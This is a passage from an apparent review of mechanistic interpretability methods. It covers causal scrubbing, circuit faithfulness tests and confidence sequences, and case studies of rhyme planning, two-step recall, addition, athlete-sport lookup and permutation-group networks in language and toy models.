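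Suppose, for example, that a variant of the parity network gets all eight even inputs right but only four of the eight odd ones, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. A researcher proposes that it computes parity. Scrubbing replaces each output with the output on a random input of the same parity. The even inputs keep their correct answers, and each odd input now has a 50 per cent chance of a correct one. Average accuracy is still 75 per cent because the replacements only move errors among the odd inputs. The hypothesis therefore recovers all of the loss, even though the network gives the wrong parity for a quarter of the inputs.

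Researchers could compare the outputs on each input instead of the averages. In this example, a quarter of the answers would change. One objection, raised in the discussion under Scheurer and colleagues' post, is that a network's output may contain random interference unrelated to why it performs well, and comparing outputs input by input would penalise a hypothesis for not explaining it.

Another remedy is to look for the permitted replacements that lower the model's performance the most. In the parity example, every odd input could receive one of the wrong answers, which would reduce accuracy to 50 per cent and show that the hypothesis is false. Scheurer and colleagues expect this approach to work on their main examples, though they note that a worst case is less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

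Redwood Research describes two more ways to get an inflated score. Some networks have components that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these components only reduce performance, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can seem to explain more than it does. A hypothesis about the IOI task would have this problem if it omitted the attention heads that make the right name less likely.

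The other way is to break up a signal that lowers the score. In the parenthesis checker, one version of the nesting hypothesis let the team take different parts of head 2.1's input from different strings. It permitted more replacements than the version that recovered 77 per cent, so it should have scored lower, but it recovered 84 per cent. The simpler version had let through stray evidence of imbalance, and mixing parts from several strings diluted that evidence. The team decided the improvement wasn't legitimate.

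### Formal tests of published circuits

A circuit is a less detailed hypothesis than the ones above, because it specifies which components matter but not necessarily what each computes. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour when they ablate everything else.

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that seemingly minor changes to the ablation method could greatly alter the scores of published circuits. They concluded that the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to do. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher might give every component outside the circuit its activation from the Oakland prompt. Those components would still carry the information that the answer should be a capital, so the circuit would need to supply only the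 state. If the activations came from unrelated text instead, the circuit would have to supply both, so it could score well on the first test and badly on the second.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of a circuit into claims that statistical tests can reject. Ideally, a circuit should perform as well as the full network, the rest of the network should contain no information about the behaviour, and every connection in the circuit should be necessary. They tested circuits from the literature against these conditions. A circuit that completes function descriptions in Python code passed the necessity test. But removing 20 per cent of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the network.

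Those two circuits correctly located the behaviour, but they included connections that the behaviour hardly needs. Finding a feature on one of those connections would therefore be weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

### Tests that allow researchers to look early

Standard error rates apply when the researcher decides beforehand how many experiments to run. In practice, researchers look at results as they come in, stop when the results seem convincing, or concentrate on cases where the hypothesis seems to be failing. A test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent has a real error rate of about 19 per cent if the researcher checks the results at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant one.

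Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a way to keep the error rate under control. The researcher first has to say which inputs and which interventions the claim covers. If $\mathcal D$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1, the quantity to estimate is

$$\theta = \mathbb E_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal D\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

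An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing $\theta$ at one sample size, fixed in advance. Asiaee uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals $C_n$ with

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95$$

so that a researcher can stop at any point. This has a cost. After 2,000 experiments, the simplest interval for a fixed sample size extends about 3 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and the simplest confidence sequence extends 7. A more complicated sequence, which gets narrower when the scores vary little, extended only about half a point in Asiaee's tests on GPT-2.

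Researchers can also go looking for failures. If they choose interventions from a distribution $q_t$ that favours suspicious cases, they multiply each score by

$$w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}$$

If researchers choose an intervention twice as often as $\Pi$ would, they give it half the weight, so the average still applies to the original claim. They must fix $q_t$ before seeing the next score and keep drawing some interventions from $\Pi$ so that no weight becomes very large. Sampling this way is better for finding failures than for confirming a good hypothesis. In one experiment with a pruned image classifier, it raised the number of runs needed to confirm a fidelity of 90 per cent from 64 to 131.

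The same experiments show how much the result depends on $\Pi$. Asiaee removed half the units from one layer of a digit classifier, then replaced the values of some remaining units with their values on another image. The reduced network agreed with the original in 99 per cent of tests when $\Pi$ gave each unit a 10 per cent chance of having its value replaced, but in only 69 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent.

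Asiaee also applied restoring patches to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the IOI task.

| Heads restored | Behaviour recovered | Runs needed to confirm at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 |
| 9 | 97.0% | 104 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 104 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 |

All five circuits pass, so the test gives no reason to choose the 13-head circuit over the 3-head one. The three heads are name movers, and restoring them also restores what earlier heads contributed to them, so the patch can succeed even if the network normally needs all 13. Asiaee says the method makes a score more reliable but can't show that the score measures the right thing.

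### When several models fit

More data won't help researchers choose between two hypotheses that make the same predictions in every experiment they run. For example, suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and that one of its hidden units computes OR and another computes AND.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
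| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last step might check that OR is on and AND is off, or it might check that the two units differ. These rules disagree only when OR is off and AND is on, and no input produces that combination. Causal scrubbing can't produce it either if it replaces both units with their values from the same other input. An interchange intervention can, by copying the AND unit from a run on two 1s into a run on two 0s. The first rule then predicts an output of 0 and the second an output of 1. But the network never reaches this state on its own, so the result may not settle which rule better describes its normal operation.

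Méloux and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, the usual criterion for a circuit, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the network under interchange interventions, the usual criterion for an algorithm, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. These ambiguities don't depend on a very flexible tool, such as the alignment maps that can match almost any algorithm to a network.

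Finding one model that passes therefore gives a researcher little reason to think it is the only one. The absence of a predicted feature can also be less damaging than it looks if another model that passes doesn't need the feature. Comparing models is useful when they predict different results for some experiment. In the parity example, one round of scrubbing distinguishes between the two ways of pairing the bits, but no amount of scrubbing on the vague hypothesis would.

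Méloux and colleagues also suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique, as long as people can use it to predict and control the network. Both accounts of the XOR network give the correct output for every input, so they are equally useful for predicting it. But someone who wants to edit the AND unit needs to know which account is right.

Shlegeris reached a similar position after coming to doubt the loss-recovered metric. He proposed using causal scrubbing to search for explanations, but judging them by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs on which the network fails. Anthropic's 2026 CHIVE evaluation also judges explanations by their use, scoring them on whether they help predict how a change to the prompt will affect the model's behaviour. A false account of the network's internals could do well on such a test if it happened to predict the behaviour correctly,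 so the test is better suited to comparing explanations for practical use than to deciding whether a particular feature exists.

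## Cases in which the network worked differently from the prediction

Researchers can also wrongly predict that a feature will be missing. Anthropic's interpretability team expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes, but found latents for rhyme words that the model had not yet written. For addition and factual recall, researchers did not find the steps that most people would predict.

### Rhyming poems in Claude 3.5 Haiku

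Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to write most of the second line without regard to its ending. Latents for the rhyme and latents for the subject would then together promote "rabbit" at the last word. This hypothesis doesn't require a latent for "rabbit" to be active any earlier.

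The attribution graph contradicted the prediction. Much of the circuit was at the line break, before the second line had begun. There, latents for the sound of "grab it" activated latents for "rabbit" and "habit", which made the model more likely to write "rabbit" several words later. The "rabbit" latents also contributed to the word "like" by activating latents for comparisons.

Latents at the line break could still have been a by-product, so the team intervened on them.

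| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The model more often chose another rhyme and led up to it differently, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit" |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" and activate "green", at one token at a time | The last word changed only when the team did this at the line break |
| Activate "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems | The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases |

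Suppressing "rabbit" gives the best evidence of planning, because it removed something that was active in an ordinary run. The 70 per cent success rate shows that later layers respond when researchers insert a planned word, but the model may not have planned a word of its own in those 25 poems. One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the latents may represent the animal as well as the word.

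These latents appeared in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed planning features in the others, since dictionaries tend to lack rare features. But the team had no independent measure of planning, so they couldn't rule out that the model sometimes writes without planning ahead.

### Two conditions for planning

Some earlier studies counted a model as planning whenever a probe could predict its future text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this is too easy. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but counting in twos takes no planning. They require a representation of the planned word that meets two causal conditions:

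1. *Forward planning*: it causes the model to produce that word later than the next token.
2. *Backward planning*: it also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

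Hanna and Ameisen tested one of the earlier probing results. In 2025, Dong and colleagues asked models to continue a story with a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from activations at the end of the prompt. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with the four most common animals, and their probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 on Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10 per cent of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

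The information the probe read at that position therefore had little influence on the choice. The model may have chosen the animal later, or relied on representations at earlier tokens, which the patch did not change. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a position's representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere, but it calls the position a "causally active planning site" only if replacing the activation redirects the rhyme.

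### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that follows.

The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. At the word "is", its latents for "accountant" activated others that promoted "an". When the researchers set the latents for the planned word to zero, the model became less likely to choose "an" correctly. On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying those latents by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random latents did not help.

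The same interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a". Models seem to output "a" by default, so they get those examples right with or without a plan. A researcher who tested only nouns that take "a" would have concluded that the model represents the noun but doesn't use it.

Most of the "accountant" latent's influence on "an" passes through later latents. To test the simpler explanation that the latent promotes "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all the other latents frozen, and the effects shrank a great deal.

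The researchers also checked whether the smaller models failed because they couldn't work out the planned word. In a similar task, a prompt describes some animals leaving, and the model has to continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are". Small models got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result in time to choose the verb.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

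To study longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines on 43 topics and had each model complete the couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. Its circuit looked more like the improvisation that Lindsey's team had expected from Claude. The model showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, latents for the approaching line ending directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copied the rhyming sound from there.

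The sound latents at the end of the first line could still have served as a plan. To test the first condition, the researchers suppressed these latents and activated those for another rhyme. The two largest models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which counts as forward planning.

For the second condition, the researchers compared lines that a model wrote with and without this steering. They removed the last word of each line and had the steered model fill it in. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have completed that line with the rhyme more often than it did the original line. The rates were about the same, which gave little evidence of backward planning.

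The researchers found occasional planning over a few words. In some couplets, a latent for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". But when they activated such latents in ordinary stories, only about 10 per cent of even the largest model's outputs included the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

### Conflicting results on the same models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a different conclusion, that implicit planning is universal and starts at about one billion parameters. They avoided dictionaries altogether. For two groups of rhyming words, such as those in "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activations over opening lines of each kind and took the difference:

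$$s = 1.5\,(\bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}})$$

Researchers added a steering vector for a new rhyme at a single token near the end of the first line. In 23 open models, including the Qwen-3 family, steering usually produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

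To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had the model fill in that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of that line had led up to it.

The two studies agree on forward planning but disagree on backward planning, partly because they measured it differently. In the test on unsteered lines, some of the success might come from the line and its last word sharing a subject, since a line about birds makes "sing" more likely even if the model never planned it. Hanna and Ameisen's test may instead understate backward planning, because they kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Their rule for identifying rhyme latents also missed many of them. Both results are compatible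 with models that prepare slightly for a rhyme.

That still leaves the contrast with Claude, where changing the planned word rewrote the whole line. Ameisen worked on both studies, so it doesn't come from rival groups reading similar data in different ways. There are several possible explanations:

- Claude 3.5 Haiku may simply be more capable. Both kinds of planning improved with size in Qwen-3, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to improve their predictions.
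- The training may differ. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the right "an" even if the model would have written "a". A model that learns from its own outputs has to live with the wrong article, which may put more pressure on it to plan.
- Lindsey and colleagues presented successful examples, while Hanna and Ameisen averaged over hundreds of couplets. Claude's average might look less impressive.
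- The Claude study used a cross-layer transcoder, and the Qwen-3 study used a separate transcoder for each layer, so the two may have missed different features.

Deciding between these would require the same test on both models, and outside researchers don't have access to Claude's activations.

### Two-step recall

The obvious prediction did best on the Dallas prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin" and suppressed each group in turn.

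| Latents suppressed | Effect on other latents | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed | The model named other state capitals |
| The word "capital" | "Say a capital" weakened, Texas hardly changed | "Austin" lost support |
| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakened | The model gave an answer that wasn't a capital |

The model therefore handles the state and the request for a capital separately, and combines them to get "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas latents with California's, the answer became "Sacramento", as the two-step hypothesis predicts. This swap is stronger evidence than the result in the first row, which direct lookup also predicts. Swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention.

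The same graph contained a direct connection from the Dallas latents to those that promote "Austin". Claude seems to use both routes at once, so neither of the original diagrams was complete. The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer when researchers activate the California latents strongly enough, but not how much each route contributes in an ordinary run. Researchers could estimate that by replacing the Texas latents with their average over many states and measuring how much preference for "Austin" remains, although any Texas information that the transcoder missed would then count towards the direct route.

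*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a step similar to the Texas one in Llama 3.1 8B, found without a transcoder. The researchers traced the circuit through individual MLP neurons and found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state. Steering those neurons changed the answer. Two different methods have therefore found the state as an intermediate step in two different models, which makes it less likely that the Texas step is a product of the transcoder.

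Researchers had often assumed that individual neurons were too tangled for this kind of work. Arora and colleagues attribute part of that impression to where researchers took their measurements. Measuring neurons inside the MLP, before the layer combines their activity into its output, gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring the output did.

### Two-step facts in general

A result on one prompt may not hold for other facts. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tracked neurons associated with particular facts while models answered questions that required several facts. The models sometimes took shortcuts instead of recalling the facts they needed. Strengthening recall improved their reasoning, which suggests that the models contained the facts but had not used them.

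In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested on a larger scale how often models that knew two facts separately could combine them without writing out the intermediate step. They removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, so that models couldn't rely on memorised pairs. The best models succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. Representations of the intermediate answer also appeared more often for the kinds of question that models could answer. The Dallas and Texas example may therefore be unusually favourable.

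*Hopping Too Late* found another way that models fail on two-step questions. The bridge entity, the equivalent of Texas, appeared in early layers, and the second step took place in later ones. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not hold the second fact. The researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones so that the model could try the second step again. For up to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. The researchers tried many copies on each question, so some of these successes may be luck.

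When a researcher can't find the intermediate entity, these studies make the direct hypothesis more credible than the Dallas example suggests. They also show why it matters whether the model answered correctly. If it didn't, the missing intermediate entity may be the reason, and its absence is little evidence of how the model works when it succeeds.

### Addition without carrying

Most people would add 36 and 59 in columns. Six plus nine is fifteen, so they write 5, carry 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A network that worked this way would need an intermediate variable for the carry, and would use it to compute the tens digit.

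Lindsey and colleagues recorded how each latent responded to 10,000 sums, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. This let them label latents by the numbers that activated them. The graph for 36 + 59 showed two paths running in parallel:

```
Rough size:   about 36  +  about 60   →  sum near 92
Last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9   →  sum ends in 5
Both:                                 →  95
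```

The last-digit path uses something like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise. The rough path's estimate replaces the carry. Adding the columns without a carry would give 85, which also ends in 5, but the estimate of 92 is closer to 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would make 95 the closest number ending in 5.

The latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the publication year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the team replaced this latent with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

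That swap is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit path, but it doesn't rule out carrying. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a 1, so the column method also predicts that only the last digit will change. A better test would swap in a pair that doesn't carry, such as "ends in 1 plus ends in 2". The column method then predicts 83, because no 1 is carried into the tens. The two-path account predicts 93, the number ending in 3 closest to the estimate.

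A probe for the carry would not settle the question either, because it could compute the carry from the latents for the last digits.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the column method, including the carried 1. The team computed the graph for that longer conversation and found the same two paths as before, so a researcher who relied on Claude's account would have started with the wrong hypothesis. They proposed that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

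### Heuristics or trigonometry

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues argue that open models do addition with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number falling in a certain range, and promote the answers that fit. No single neuron is reliable, but together they favour the right answer.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that models place numbers on a helix. One coordinate grows with the size of the number, while others go round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so the position of a number gives its last digit. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles:

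$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A 6 lies at 216 degrees and a 9 at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5.

Both studies included the model GPT-J, so the choice of network doesn't fully explain the difference between their accounts. They may be describing one mechanism at two levels. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 5 looks like a heuristic by itself, but a group of such neurons, one for each final digit, can represent a position on a circle. Both accounts also resemble what Lindsey's team found, because they combine rough size with a repeating pattern and don't need a carry.

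The lookup-table and angle-addition hypotheses can still make different predictions. In a lookup table, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 are separate entries, so damaging one should leave the other intact. If the model adds angles, both sums use the same operation, so damaging it should affect both. Claude's separate latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" seems to be evidence for the table. But a sparse dictionary tends to split a circle into many latents, so the transcoder could have made a rotation look like a table.

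### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered about 1,500 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. The team narrowed the lookup of an athlete's sport to five MLP layers, which receive the first name and surname added together and produce an activation from which a linear probe can read the sport. This reduced model was right 86 per cent of the time on a filtered set of athletes.

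The five layers can't just add up evidence from each name. If they did, then

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

so a score that was high for the two real basketball players would also have to be high for at least one of the invented ones. Something in the layers has to respond to the combination of names. A single neuron can do this by computing

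$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$$

which is above zero only when both names are present.

The team tested two hypotheses about how the network maps a person's name to their sport. In *single-step detokenization*, many neurons each detect combinations of names and directly output all the facts the model has stored about the person. In *hash and lookup*, the first layers scramble each full name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers map the codes to sports. The team stated both hypotheses in a strong form that they didn't expect to be exactly true, so that the experiments could refute them.

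| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The five layers work in parallel, so cutting the connections between them does no harm | Performance dropped, especially after cuts to connections from the first of the five |
| Single step | The same neurons supply every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, different neurons mattered for almost every fact |
| Single step | The neurons that promote a sport detect the combination of names themselves | They did typically only about 23 per cent of this, and earlier layers did the rest |
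| Hash and lookup | A probe for the sport fails in the early layers, then suddenly succeeds | Accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step at one layer |
| Hash and lookup | The early layers treat famous and unknown names alike | Famous names produced larger outputs |
| Hash and lookup | The early layers break up the simple sum of the two names | They did so to a large extent, but not completely |

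The 23 per cent comes from a measure of how far a neuron responds to the combination of names. With $E(M, J)$ as its average activity for Michael Jordan, and $\bar M$ and $\bar J$ standing for other first names and surnames, the measure is

$$E(M,J) - E(\bar M,J) - E(M,\bar J) + E(\bar M,\bar J)$$

The measure is zero for a neuron that only adds its responses to the two names, and positive for one that responds to the pair. The team compared the amount created by a neuron's own activation function with the total amount present.

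These results refute single-step detokenization and the strong form of hash and lookup. They are consistent with a weaker form of hash and lookup, in which the early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport. The team points out that this form is very hard to refute, so the results are only weak evidence for it.

The team found one neuron that was easy to describe. It was more active for baseball players than for others, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Even this neuron responded to unrelated text, such as a heading for external links. The team stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work, without having described how the layers compute the answer.

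### Why a lookup may have no steps to find

The team suggests that the network may have no meaningful intermediate values to find. A rule for adding numbers produces intermediate values that a researcher can look for. But knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict what George Brett played, so a network has to store each athlete's sport separately. Training therefore doesn't favor intermediate values that a person could interpret.

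The experiments are compatible with this but don't establish it. The layers do build on one another's results, so intermediate states exist, and the team couldn't interpret them. They also had data on only 1,500 athletes to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, so many explanations could fit the data. But they trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, where they could generate as much data as they wanted. These networks were no easier to interpret, so a shortage of data is a less likely reason for the failure.

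The team recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a list of attributes, and studying how later layers use those attributes. In the Dallas prompt, a researcher can reasonably expect to find a representation of Texas, but not recognisable steps between Dallas and Texas. Failing to find those steps wouldn't count against the two-step model.

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) later studied how models use the attributes to complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent mechanisms that each contribute to the score of the right answer. In simplified terms, one mechanism promotes whatever the model associates with the Colosseum, and another promotes countries in general.

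| Possible answer | From "Colosseum" | From "country" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither mechanism alone scores Italy above every alternative, but their sum does. A researcher who expected a single component to select the right answer wouldn't find one in such a network, even though every part of the mechanism would be visible.

How the early layers store the facts remains an open question. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) constructed MLPs that store chosen facts. This can show what an MLP can store and how compactly, but a trained network may store its facts differently, and Dugan and colleagues describe the mechanisms in trained models as still unclear.

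## The risks of adopting a detailed causal model early

A researcher who settles on a detailed causal model early tends to measure the quantities that appear in the model. The tests can then succeed even if the model is wrong. The researcher may also treat results that don't fit as side effects, never write down a competing model, and publish an account that others build on. Each of these happened to some degree in a dispute about small networks that combine permutations, even though conditions were unusually good: the researchers could run the networks on every possible input, and mathematicians had long understood the task.

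### Two ways to combine permutations

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a row of objects. Doing one permutation after another gives a permutation, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it, so the permutations form a *group*. The disputed networks received two of the 120 permutations of five objects and had to output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

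The networks had a single hidden layer, typically of 128 neurons. Call the permutation that comes first $y$ and the one that follows it $x$. Each neuron adds a number that depends on $x$ to a number that depends on $y$ and applies a ReLU to the total. Leaving out a constant, the score for a candidate answer $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,]$$

Three cups are enough to show both algorithms that researchers proposed. The cups start in the order A B C. Swapping the first two gives B A C, and then swapping the last two gives B C A, which is the right answer.

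Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A *representation* $\rho$ gives every permutation a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network

1. looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$;
2. multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$;
3. multiplies the result by $\rho(z^{-1})$ for each candidate $z$, and adds up the diagonal entries.

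The final sum is largest for the right answer. With the simplest matrices for three cups, it equals the number of cups that the candidate puts in the right place.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed that neurons rule out positions for individual objects. The permutations that leave cup A in place form a smaller group, which divides all the permutations into blocks of equal size called *cosets*. One coset contains every permutation that puts cup A in position 3.

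A neuron for that coset could work as follows. Give the three positions the numbers $v = 2, 0, -2$, and let the neuron compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}[\,v(p) - v(q)\,]$$

where $q$ is the position in which the first permutation leaves cup A, and $p$ is the position from which the second permutation fills position 3. If cup A ends up in position 3, then $p$ and $q$ are the same and the neuron is silent. If the neuron is active, cup A must be somewhere else, and the network lowers the score of every candidate that puts it in position 3.

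Nine such neurons, one for each cup and position, solve the task because they penalize every wrong answer and never the right one. For a wrong answer, the differences for the three cups add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and produces a penalty.

| Candidate | Matrices: cups in the right place | Cosets: total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| B C A | 3 | 0 |
| B A C | 1 | 2 |
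| A C B | 1 | 2 |
| C B A | 1 | 4 |
| A B C | 0 | 4 |
| C A B | 0 | 4 |

Both methods choose B C A, and they rank the wrong answers similarly. The two columns have a correlation of −0.89. A researcher who found that a network's scores followed the first column would therefore learn little about which method the network used.

### Tests that suited the model

Some of the evidence for the matrix account was of this kind. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores and practically all the variance in the input embeddings. Removing the matrix product from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

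Chughtai and colleagues copied most of these tests from work by Nanda and others on networks that do modular addition. They measured how much of the network fell within patterns that representation theory supplies, or removed those patterns and watched the loss. They didn't test a rival algorithm that would produce the same patterns, and they worked out how the neurons multiply for only the simplest representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

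Two results fitted the causal model badly. In the largest cluster of neurons, the matrix product explained only 11.3 per cent of the variance, and 12.1 per cent matched neither the product nor the inputs. The team suggested that this remainder was a by-product of multiplying with a single ReLU, and found that removing it did no harm. This showed that the remainder wasn't needed, but did not explain why the neurons had the shape they did.

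The other puzzle concerned two representations with matrices of the same size. The team had expected it to be arbitrary which one a network learned, but networks learned one much more often, even though the other performs better for the same total weight. They reported this but did not explain it.

Stander and colleagues started from the same observation, that a few representations accounted for most of the activity. They then looked at the numbers entering individual neurons and noticed that each neuron took only a handful of distinct values. For each neuron $f$, they searched all 156 subgroups (smaller groups inside the full one) for the subgroup $H$ with the lowest

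$$C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{\text{cosets}} \mathrm{Var}[f \text{ within the coset}]}{\mathrm{Var}[f]}$$

A value near zero means the neuron's input depends only on the coset. Most neurons scored below one millionth, far too low to result from picking the best of 156 candidates. Removing the neurons that fitted no coset left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

The team searched for the lookup tables and matrix products that the other account required, and found them only for the simplest representation. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce output scores like those Chughtai's team had reported. Their case was strong up to this point. They then ran a series of interventions to confirm the coset algorithm, and every result agreed with it.

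*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated those interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups except the trivial one, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations of five | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
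|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

Stander's team had given special weight to the last intervention, because it lowered the loss and they saw no reason for the matrix account to predict that. It lowered the loss modulo 53 as well, from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain why. ReLU can be written as

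$$\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}|t|$$

and in their account of the network the $\tfrac{1}{2}t$ terms cancel when the neurons are added together. Using $|t|$ instead simply doubles what remains, and a network that is already right becomes more confident.

The interventions could have refuted the coset account, so they did test it. But a network that uses a different algorithm also passes these tests, and running them on such a network first would have shown this.

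### What decided between the accounts

Both teams had described real properties of the neurons. Every network Wu and colleagues examined had neurons that depended on a single representation and were constant on cosets. But neither team had explained how the neurons fit together.

For three cups, the combined account can be pictured as an equilateral triangle. Each permutation of the cups corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the triangle's corners onto one another, and the matrices for these movements form a representation. Projecting the corners onto a suitable line puts them at 2, 0 and −2, the values used by the coset neuron above. The neuron takes three values because the triangle has three corners, and since they are all corners of the same triangle, the neuron belongs to a single representation.

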